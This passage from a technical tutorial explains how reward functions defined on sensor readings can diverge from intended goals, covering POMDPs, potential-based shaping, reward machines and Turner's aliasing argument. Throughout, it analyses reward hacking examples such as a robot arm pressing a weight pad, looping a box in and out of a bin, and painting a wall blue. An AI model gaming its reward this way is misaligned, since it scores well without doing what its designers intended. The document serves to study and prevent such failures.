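# Defining rewards over states that are seen only through sensors

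## States, sensor readings and rewards: the basic setup

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward over time. For example, the designer of a chess program can set the reward to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and the agent learns how to play through training.

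This method suits chess because the computer has an exact record of the board. A robot has no such record of the room around it. Both the robot and the software that computes its reward have only readings from cameras, scales and touch sensors, so someone has to decide which images or weights count as success. If those readings can also occur when the robot has failed at the task, it will sometimes be rewarded for failing.

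For example, a robot arm might have to put a 400-gram box in a bin that has a weight pad in its floor and a camera above it. The reward program gives a reward of 1 as soon as the pad reads over 300 grams, and the attempt then ends. The program does not check whether the object on the pad is the box.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six parts:

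- A set S of states. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, whether or not anything measures it. For the robot it includes the positions of the arm and the box, and also how worn the gripper is.
- A set A of actions, such as turning a joint or opening the gripper.
- Transition probabilities T(s' | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'.
- A reward r(s, a, s') for each transition, meaning each step from a state, through an action, to the next state.
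- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count.
- Probabilities for the state in which an attempt, or episode, begins.

At each step, the agent receives the current state and the latest reward, learns from them and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a new reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it may be partly random. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

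Along a trajectory the rewards add up to the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.60 to the return, and the same reward after twenty steps adds about 0.36, so delivering the box quickly is worth more than delivering it slowly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that the expected total would be the same if rewards counted in full but the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

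States are Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. If it matters whether someone emptied the bin a minute ago, the modeller has to include that fact in the state.

Some authors write the reward as r(s) or r(s, a). Abel points out that r(s, a, s') includes both as special cases. The extra generality is useful for the robot. When it opens its gripper above the bin, the box may drop in, or it may catch the rim and fall on the floor. The starting state and action are the same in both cases, so the reward can differ between them only if it depends on the next state, s'.

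### Adding sensors

So far the agent has observed the state directly, which is rare outside games and simulations. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes perceives a corridor as a corner, or a T-junction as an L-junction. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses the example of a physician who must choose between waiting, further tests and surgery, but can observe the disease only through symptoms and test results.

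The standard model for both cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), in which S, A, T and R form an ordinary Markov decision process. Ω is the set of possible readings. A reading is whatever a sensor reports about the state, and the technical literature calls it an observation. The function O(s', a, o) gives the probability of reading o after action a has led to state s'. With the box flat on the pad, O might put nearly all the probability on readings between 398 and 402 grams. The formula includes the action because some actions are taken to produce readings, as when a physician orders a blood test.

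*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes two extreme cases. If every state has its own sensor reading, the agent in effect sees the state, and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If all states give the same reading, the agent has to act without any sensor information about which state it is in.

Between these ends the agent has to remember. As Hauskrecht notes, its actions can depend only on past readings and past actions, never on the states. That history grows with every step, so theorists usually compress it into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After action a and reading o, the new belief in state s' is proportional to

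O(s', a, o) × Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s),

where b is the old belief. The sum predicts where the action led, and the factor in front corrects the prediction in the light of the reading.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent's initial belief assigns a probability of one third to each of those three cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it the wrong way, and it does not see the goal. Its belief now assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to cells one, two and four. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has inferred from two readings that look uninformative that it is probably at the far end. If the agent has a correct model and computes its belief properly,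 no further detail about the past would improve its decisions.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) applies the same mathematics to planning by language models. It also notes that finding an exact solution is generally intractable when the number of steps is finite, and that no algorithm can solve every case when the number is infinite. Working systems therefore use approximate solutions.

In this model, the agent sees the world only through its sensors, but R takes the true state as its input. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), which deals with steering a physical system from partial measurements, notes that researchers commonly assume the reward is observable even when the full state is hidden. Its own method computes the reward from an estimate of the state, partly because a real controller would not have the true state, and partly because training became unstable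 when the estimated and true states differed and the agent predicted future reward from the estimate but received rewards based on the true state.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) model the agent and the reward function as each receiving a sensor reading of the state. The two readings may be the same, and for simplicity the paper mostly assumes that they are. They differ in the box example, where the robot has the camera and the pad but the reward program uses only the pad.

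### The chain from state to reward

With sensors on the payer's side, a payment comes about in three links.

| Link | In the box example | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| State to reading | The box presses on the pad, which shows 401 grams | Which sensors to install, and where |
| Reading to label | The program compares 401 with 300 and records "box in bin" | The threshold and the name of the event |
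| Label to reward | The program pays 1 | The amount |

The designer has less control over the link from state to reading than over the other two. Once the pad is in the floor, hardware and physics determine how it responds to a given state, and the designer can measure that response but not choose it. Whether a feature of the state is hidden also depends on the equipment. Langdon, Song and Niv (2019), in *Uncovering the ‘state’*, a review of research on learning in animals and people, give the example of a visual cue that signals a reward, which a blind animal cannot observe. Similarly, colour is hidden from a bin without a camera.

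The link between a sensor reading and its label is purely a convention, and conventions vary across robotics papers. In *Robotic Grasping using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot closes its gripper at the end of an attempt. If the fingers stop before they meet, the program records that the robot has grasped an object. *VTLA-RL* (2026) uses touch sensing to help grasp drinks containers of varying weight, but its success criterion leaves out contact force, which a person handling a milk carton would care about.

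*CLAW* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup close to the weight pad. A robot loads sweets or garlic into a bowl on a digital scale and must stop at 20, 30 or 40 grams. A small vision model labels each image of the scale's display "continue" or "stop" and passes the label to the model that moves the arm. With this label, the robot stopped at the right weight in all 20 trials of every task. A version trained on demonstrations but not given the label grasped just as reliably but stopped correctly in at most 35% of trials, even though one of its cameras faced the scale throughout. CLAW uses the label to steer the robot, not to give a reward, but the step from a number on a display to a named condition is the same.

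Labels of this kind are sometimes wrong, and researchers occasionally count the errors. The robot in *QT-Opt* (2018) learned to pick objects out of a bin. To score an attempt, the program took a picture of the bin, had the arm try to drop whatever it held, took a second picture and compared the two. If enough pixels differed, it gave a reward of 1. A later check of 28 recorded failures found that 3 were actually successes, probably because small objects had changed too few pixels. The policy still reached a 96% success rate, so errors of this size did little harm. But the check covered only recorded failures, so it could not have found the opposite error, a reward for an empty gripper.

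For the robot with the box, the pad and the task can come apart in at least three ways:

1. Something other than the box supplies the weight. A 350-gram wrench falls into the bin, or the arm itself pushes down on the pad. The pad measures correctly and the program pays, while the box is still on the table. This is a false positive: a reading that the program labels as success although the robot has not done the task.
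2. The box is in the bin, but its weight is not all on the pad. It leans against the wall, the pad carries 250 of its 400 grams, and the robot gets nothing for a job it has done.
3. The pad shows a number that is not the weight. It may have drifted since its last calibration. Or a falling object may push it above 300 for an instant on impact, so that a box can trigger the payment and then bounce out.

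Moving the threshold does not fix all three problems. A limit of 380 grams would exclude the wrench, but it would reject more leaning boxes, and the arm could still reach the limit by pushing harder. If the arm presses with a force equal to the box's weight, the sensor gives the same reading as it does for the box. The literature calls this problem aliasing.

### Intended reward, implemented reward and what the agent learns

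The intended reward is defined on real states and would express what the designer wants. A first attempt for the robot sets r(s, a, s') to 1 if the action brings the box to rest in the bin and 0 otherwise. The implemented reward is what the program computes from sensor readings and gives to the agent. Everitt and colleagues treat it as the product of a process that includes the reward function and the machinery that collects sensor data for it. An error in either part can make the implemented reward wrong.

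Sensors are only one source of difference between the two rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always works from an approximation. The designer of the bin presumably also wants the box undamaged and no one's fingers caught under it, but even with a perfect pad, the agent would still be rewarded for a crushed box.

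It is possible to put both rewards on the same footing by translating the implemented one back into states. If the program looks only at the latest reading, its average payment for reaching state s' by action a is

Σₒ O(s', a, o) × pay(o),

where pay(o) is 1 for readings over 300 grams and 0 for the rest. This is just the chance that the pad reads over 300 in that state. Some invented figures show what happens:

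| Result of the action | Intended reward | Chance of a reading over 300 g | Average implemented reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lies flat in the bin | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Box leans against the bin wall | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Arm presses on the pad, box on the table | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top and bottom rows are worth the same to an agent that maximises expected return. If pressing takes fewer steps than fetching the box, discounting makes pressing worth more.

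*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the disagreement as the implemented reward minus the true one, then averages its absolute size over the states and actions that a policy visits. The averaging is useful because it shows how the gap depends on the policy. An untrained arm that rarely touches the pad has an average gap near zero, so a designer who tests the reward on such an arm will find little wrong with it. A policy that presses on the pad in every attempt has a large gap under the same reward program.

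The trained agent may pursue neither reward. Training adjusts a policy using limited experience, so the resulting policy can fall short of maximizing the implemented reward or pursue something that only correlated with it. If the bin always stood on the left during training, the robot may have learned to carry boxes to the left. AI safety researchers call the match between the designer's aim and the training reward outer alignment, and the match between that reward and what the trained system pursues inner alignment. Everitt and colleagues analyze only outer alignment.

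It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is maximising a badly written reward or has not trained enough to find the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows this in a small grid world with a goal and some pits, where the best policy can be calculated exactly. When the reward for falling into a pit was +20, the best policy was to walk into the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. It was maximising a badly written reward. At +5 the agent also headed for the pit, but this was the wrong choice even by the reward as written, because the pit becomes the best option only above about 7.8. The agent had settled for a shortcut because it had not trained enough. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that this case was first mistaken for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designer meant. The exact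 calculation revealed the mistake, but nobody can do that calculation for a robot arm in a real room.

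## Defining rewards on transitions between abstract states

The attempt ends when the box lands in the bin, so the robot can receive its reward only once. If the robot keeps running after the delivery, the designer has to choose between rewarding a state, with 1 at every step that leaves the box in the bin, and rewarding a transition, with 1 each time the box goes from outside the bin to inside.

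If the program rewards the state of the box being in the bin, the robot does best to put the box in and leave it there. If the program rewards each entry into the bin, leaving the box there brings no further reward, but the robot can take it out, put it back and get another reward of 1. Even with perfect sensors, the robot will spend its time moving one box in and out.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

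Rewarding the agent for being in a state carries a different risk, because the agent may prolong that state. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every step in which the gripper holds the box, to encourage the robot to carry it to the bin. With γ at 0.95, holding the box forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2. Delivering it ends the attempt and brings only 1, so the robot's best policy is never to let go. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with reward functions written by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

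### Payments that cancel around a loop

The paper behind Klassen's slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a form of payment that no loop can exploit. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a number for each state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. For a step from s to s' the program pays

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The literature calls this potential-based reward shaping, where "shaping" means adding rewards to guide learning. For the bin, let Φ be 1 when the box is inside and 0 when it is outside, and let γ be 0.9. There are four possible payments:

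- The box goes in: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.
- The box comes out: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.
- The box stays in: 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.
- The box stays out: 0.

If the robot puts the box in and takes it out on the next step, the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, so the loop's total reward is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The reward of −0.1 for a box that stays in keeps the total at zero when the robot waits before taking the box out. Without it, the robot could put the box in, wait one step and take it out again, for a total reward of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09.

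The same cancellation works for any trajectory. Over n steps, the discounted payments are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀. In a run that never ends, the other term goes to zero if the potentials are bounded. Every policy therefore collects the same total from these rewards, so adding them to a task reward does not change the ranking of policies.

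The table compares four reward rules for a run that never ends, with γ = 0.9. For simplicity, each entry or exit takes one step, and the first entry happens immediately.

| The program pays | Put the box in and leave it | Put it in, take it out, repeat | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step with the box in the bin | 10 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 1 per entry | 1 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 1 per entry, −1 per exit | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
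| γΦ(s') − Φ(s) only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row show that the potential-based rewards remove the incentive to loop but give the robot no reason to deliver the box. They can only guide an agent that gets a separate reward for the task. If that separate reward is 1 per entry, looping remains the best policy, because shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal under the separate reward, even when that policy is a bad one.

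The third rule does what the designer wants, and it is closely related to the first. It results from giving a reward of 0.1 for each step that leaves the box in the bin and adding the potential terms. An entry then earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, a stay earns 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and an exit earns −1. A designer who wants the box to remain in the bin can therefore reward either the state or the change, provided that the penalty for an exit equals the reward for an entry.

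Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure that the best policy stays the same.

When an episode ends, the potential of its final state stays in the sum of rewards and can change which ending the agent learns to prefer. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, entering the first brings 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and entering the second brings 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no task reward. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops fixes this. That includes episodes that stop because time has run out, even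 if the same state has a different potential in the middle of another episode.

With that rule in place, the potential does not have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that processes images and text, and notes that the best policies stay the same even if the model's scores are wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) limits the classical guarantee to potentials that stay fixed during training. A later result, which the image-based method relies on, extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but the added rewards must still be differences of potentials. The reward functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* do not have this form, so the guarantee does not cover them.

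### What shaping does during training

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent in training may never find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The agents saw only nearby cells. The experiments varied the reward but kept the learning algorithm the same.

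In 20 of the runs, the agent received a bonus for every step that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. None of these agents learned its task. After training, they moved in loops in nearly every test episode. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents whose bonuses were calculated from the same distances using the potential formula.

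The formula prevented that failure but did not always help. On the lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit over no shaping, and it raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. The potentials were negative, and the rule for endings sets the potential of lava to 0, so halfway along the route a step into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step gave about 0.12. The shaping rewards for a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has only begun to learn still gets the larger reward immediately.

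A potential based on the shortest path around the lava worked much better, raising the average success rate over training from 0.56 to 0.84 for agents that saw a 7-by-7 area. On the wall task with a 5-by-5 view, though, 3 of 10 runs with this potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. The researchers suspected that the small reward for standing still, which is positive when potentials are negative, was the cause. They shifted the potentials so that standing still was penalized, but 2 of 10 runs still failed for unknown reasons.

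### Grouping detailed states

The potential for the bin depends only on whether the box is inside. Most reward definitions leave out detail in this way, since nobody can write a separate reward for every position of the arm. The designer groups detailed states into abstract states, such as "box on the table", "box in the gripper" and "box in the bin", and defines rewards on transitions between the groups.

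Formally, a function Z assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state Z(s). The program then pays R(Z(s), a, Z(s')) for a step from s to s'. This reward is exact if it matches the intended reward on every possible step:

r(s, a, s') = R(Z(s), a, Z(s')) for all s, a and s'.

The designer must want to give the same reward to any two steps that use the same action and connect the same two groups of states. If the designer cares only that the box is in the bin, all its resting positions there can go into one group without loss.

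An agent that plans entirely in terms of groups also needs the probability that an action leads to any given other group to be the same from every state in the current group. The group "in the gripper" fails this condition if it includes both firmly held and slipping boxes, because a slipping box is less likely to reach the bin.

Now suppose that the box may break. The intended reward is 1 for an intact box in the bin and −5 for a broken one, but the designer has a single abstract state, "in the bin", for both. No single number is right for that transition. The designer might watch the current policy, see that 90% of boxes arrive intact, and use the average:

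0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

This figure is correct for the policy that produced it. But a faster policy might break half the boxes, and its true average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

The program pays 0.4 for every delivery whichever policy the robot uses. Say the careful policy takes 20 steps, the fast one takes 10, and γ is 0.95:

| Policy | Boxes broken | Return the program pays | Return the designer intends |
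|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 20 steps | 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fast, 10 steps | 50% | 0.24 | −1.20 |

Training therefore moves the robot towards the fast policy, and as it does, the average used to set the reward becomes inaccurate. Remeasuring the average would fix this only until the policy changed again. Splitting the group into "in the bin, intact" and "in the bin, broken" is a more lasting fix because it makes the reward exact under any policy, but a weight pad cannot distinguish the two.

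Some groupings are close enough without being exact. If the abstract reward is never wrong by more than ε on any step, then for any policy the return is wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95 that is 20ε, so an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.2. Abel studies this kind of approximate grouping and identifies families of groupings for which there is a bound on the loss from using the grouped problem's best policy in the original problem. Such bounds don't help with the broken boxes, where a reward of 0.4 is off by 5.4.

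*Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (Burden and Kudenko, 2020) builds abstract states automatically by dividing each dimension of the state, such as position or speed, into equal intervals. Every combination of intervals is an abstract state, or cell. The agent first explores while the program records which cells follow which. The program then gives every move between cells a reward of −1, calculates how many moves each cell is from the goal, and uses the result as the potential for shaping.

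A flat penalty per move between cells ignores how long each move takes. Imagine one route through three cells that take ten steps each to cross, and another through four cells that take five steps each. The first route gets the smaller total penalty, although it takes 30 steps and the second takes 20. Burden and Kudenko acknowledge that their method can reward poor behaviour where an agent crosses cells slowly. The problem is worse in their Catcher game, in which the agent slides sideways to catch falling squares and its speed is part of the state.

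They also considered using the average reward the agent collected while moving from one cell to the next. This worked in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, but it did badly in Puddle World, where the agent loses reward by wading through a puddle. An exploring agent often takes clumsy routes, which lowered the average for moves that a better agent could make while losing less reward. The average reflected the old policy in both this example and the bin example, making good routes look too bad here and the fast policy look too good there.

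The method still learned faster than the same algorithm without shaping in all three games. One reason may be that the abstract rewards are used only to compute a potential, so most errors in them slow learning without changing its target. Some errors could still change the target, because the program gives shaping rewards only when the agent changes cell, while the exact formula also requires them when the agent stays in the same cell.

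### Reward machines

A designer often wants to reward a sequence of events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, do this with a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and keeps track of how far the task has got. A reward machine has these parts:

- A finite set U of machine states, with a starting state u₀.
- A finite set F of terminal states, in which the task is over.
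- A set P of propositions, which are named events or properties such as "gold" or "depot".
- A transition rule δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state. Here u is the current machine state, and σ is the set of propositions that are true for the latest step.
- A reward rule δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the number to pay on that machine transition.

The machine also needs a labelling function L(s, a, s') to connect it to the environment. This function takes a step in the environment and returns the set σ of propositions that hold for it. After each step from s to s', the program computes σ = L(s, a, s'), gives the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves the machine from u to δᵤ(u, σ).

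Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version a simple reward machine. In the general version, δᵣ depends only on u and returns a reward function r(s, a, s') for the program to use while the machine is in state u. The general version can do everything the simple one can.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use the example of a mining robot on a grid. It has to dig up gold and then reach the depot. "Gold" is true when the robot digs in one of the four rightmost cells, and "depot" is true in the bottom-left cell. The machine has three states:

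| Machine state | What happens | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no gold yet | Gold | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no gold yet | Depot | u₂ (end) | 0 |
| u₀: no gold yet | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has gold | Depot | u₂ (end) | 1 |
| u₁: has gold | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The state of this environment is only the robot's position. The final step into the depot is therefore the same triple (s, a, s') whether or not the robot has dug up gold, so a reward function on single transitions must give it the same reward in both cases. If that step is rewarded, the robot goes straight to the depot. If the designer also rewards digging, the robot can stay on the right-hand side and dig for ever.

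The machine distinguishes the two arrivals because it is in u₁ in one case and u₀ in the other. The robot's policy must also depend on the machine state. From a cell in the middle of the grid, the robot should go right in u₀ and left in u₁. If the state includes both the environment state and the machine state, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning algorithms apply. A designer could get the same effect by adding "has gold" to the state by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov.

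A machine can also stop the robot from collecting more reward by repeatedly taking the box out of the bin and putting it back, without having to end the attempt. It starts in "not delivered", gives a reward of 1 when the box first goes in, and moves to "delivered", where it gives no reward. But the robot now has no reason to leave the box in the bin, so the designer may want to add a penalty in the second state for taking it out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes more generally that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

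The labelling function groups transitions much as Z groups states. Two propositions give four possible label sets, and the simple machine treats all steps with the same label set alike. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) therefore requires the labels to keep enough information from the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. If broken boxes matter, the labels "in bin" and "on table" don't meet this requirement until "broken" is added. The formal definition assumes that L can access the true states, but a real program has to infer the labels from sensor readings and can get them wrong.

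Even with correct labels, an agent can act poorly if it treats each machine transition as a goal in itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an office robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. One of their learning methods trains a separate policy for each machine transition, with a bonus for completing it. The policy for "get coffee" learns to go to the nearest coffee station, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter, because the label "coffee" covers both stations and the bonus doesn't depend on the walk that follows. Their other main method avoids this by learning one policy for the whole task. It also trains that policy on what would have happened at each step in every other machine state, so an agent that wanders into the office without coffee still learns the way there.

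A machine with one state can express any reward that depends on a single transition. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on sequences, alternatives, loops and forbidden events. Formally, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. A machine with enough states can reward the third delivery and ignore the fourth, but no finite machine can keep an unlimited count, so none can give a reward that depends on the total number of deliveries. Standard machines also assign a fixed reward to each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* shows that they cannot represent a noisy reward, such as a price that varies from one sale to the next, and extends the definition to allow random rewards.

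### Tasks that no reward on single transitions can express

If the designer added the mining robot's load to the state, the robot would not need a machine. But with the set of states fixed, some environments have tasks that no reward on single transitions can express, even if the reward depends on s, a and s' together. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

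One of their examples is a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot might travel back and forth between two tables and lift with its left or right arm at each. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to use one arm at the first table and the other arm at the second, but does not care which arm it uses at which table.

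Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for using the left and right arm at the first table, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second. Over one round trip, the two acceptable policies earn

L₁ + γR₂ and R₁ + γL₂,

and the two unacceptable ones, which use the same arm throughout, earn

L₁ + γL₂ and R₁ + γR₂.

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same average return. For any choice of rewards, at least one unacceptable policy therefore does at least as well as the worse acceptable one. If the acceptable policies have equal returns and neither unacceptable policy does better, all four returns are equal.

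A reward machine solves the problem by recording which arm the robot used at the first table and giving a reward of 1 if the robot uses the other arm at the second. As in the gold example, the reward has to depend on information that the current transition doesn't contain.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a task is expressible. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it in a single choice of action. It calculates how often each policy visits each state, turns the comparisons into linear inequalities, and either finds a reward function that satisfies them or reports that none exists. They applied the test to random sets of policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one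 another.

The test requires an exact model of a finite environment. This is a serious restriction, because a reward function that expresses a task in one environment may not express it in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They also assume deterministic policies and rewards, and they do not consider whether an agent would learn the task easily.

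*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of goal that designers often have: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and what it calls modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For each kind, it shows exactly when a reward on single transitions can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies. For example, a risk-averse designer might prefer a robot policy that reliably earns 0.4 to one that averages 0.5 but occasionally breaks a box. An agent that maximises expected return on those rewards will choose the second policy.

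## When the same reading can mean different things

Those limits apply even to a reward program with access to the true state. A program that has only readings is also limited because it must give the same reward to every state that produces the same reading. A reading of 401 grams can come from the box, for which the intended reward is 1, or from the pressing arm, for which it is 0. Any reward the designer assigns to this reading will be off by at least 0.5 in one case or the other.

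This aliasing resembles the problem of the broken boxes, but there the designer could choose to split the abstract state. Here the hardware determines which states are grouped together, and the designer can separate them only by adding or moving sensors.

Some shared readings are harmless. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a four-cell corridor where three cells look identical but the goal has its own reading, so a program that rewards that reading never rewards the wrong cell.

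### Turner's argument

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that aliasing could defeat any reward function that grades each reading on its own. The argument sets aside agents that interfere with the reward signal itself, and it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the grading is as good as it could be. For any image from the agent's camera, the program returns the score that a moral and intelligent person would give after thinking about the image at length.
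2. The agent cannot see the whole world at once, so many states give the same image. A black image could come from a dark room or a broken camera. An image of people dying could be real or a perfect forgery.
3. No score is right for all the states behind an image, and more thought about the image does not help, because the missing information is not in it.
4. The designer can give up on accurate scores and look for scores that happen to make the agent behave well. But the behaviour that a set of scores encourages depends on what the agent is able to do.
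5. A capable agent that plans far ahead will find the sequence of images with the highest total score, even if the designer never thought of it.

Turner concluded that nobody can tell whether such a reward function is good by examining it alone, because it can only be good or bad for a particular agent in a particular environment.

For example, a designer wants a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room, and rewards it at each step for the share of its camera image that is blue. If the robot can only pick up and move blocks, this reward might work well. If it also has a brush and some blue paint, it can get a higher reward by painting a wall blue and looking at it.

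It matters how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the gathered blocks fill 30% of the image, giving a reward of 0.3 per step. Painting the wall takes 20 steps with no reward, but after that the whole image is blue and the reward is 1 per step.

| What the robot does | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the blocks | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Paints the wall, then looks at it | 1.2 | 7.2 |

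The reward function, the camera and the paint are the same in both columns. With γ at 0.9, the best policy is the one the designer intended, but with γ at 0.95, the best policy is to paint the wall. Without the paint, the reward would be fine in both cases.

In the discussion that followed, Turner made the stronger claim that some classes of reward function contain no good member, which is different from saying that a good one exists but is hard to write down. If the reward must be a weighted sum of the camera's colour values, every choice of weights except all zeros would lead an ideally capable planner to disaster. The claim is plausible for weighted sums, because such a sum is highest when every colour value is at its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its weight. The highest-scoring image is therefore a fixed pattern of extreme colours, unrelated to any task.

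Rewards computed from images can still work in practice. QT-Opt trained a reliable policy with a reward that compared two pictures, presumably because an arm above a bin has few ways to change the picture other than by picking something up.

### How far the argument reaches

Turner thought the argument also holds for rewards computed from the last few readings together, unless the number of readings is enormous. Programs that learn Atari games often receive the last four frames, which is enough if four frames determine what happens next. But four consecutive weight readings from the pad do not distinguish a box from an arm that keeps pressing.

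More informative readings probably reduce the problem. A camera next to the pad would show whether the weight comes from the box or the arm, but neither sensor would show that the contents of a closed box had broken.

In one sense, the problem goes away if the agent and the reward program can see the full state. Turner refers to a theorem, proved for finite environments without randomness, that some reward function then has a desirable policy as its only best policy. If the reward can depend on the action, the program can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the designer wants in that state, and 0 otherwise. Only an agent that always takes the right action then gets 1 at every step. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results of Abel and colleagues, because the sets they show to be inexpressible contain several acceptable policies. But the designer would need to know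 the right action in every state, and a designer who can see the full state could still reward blue pixels.

Turner no longer endorses the 2019 argument, because it treats a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. Turner's later essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as shaping the agent's internal computations during training. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines that led it to recognise and seek out trash, and the trained robot need not care about the reward itself. On this view, a robot that never paints anything during training gets no reward for painting, and may well end up gathering blocks.

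This objection weakens the assumption that the agent will find the best policy. It does not affect the point about missing information, since the image of a blue wall is the same however the robot was trained. And if a robot does try the paint during training, the program will reward it for doing so.

### Grading histories, beliefs and concepts

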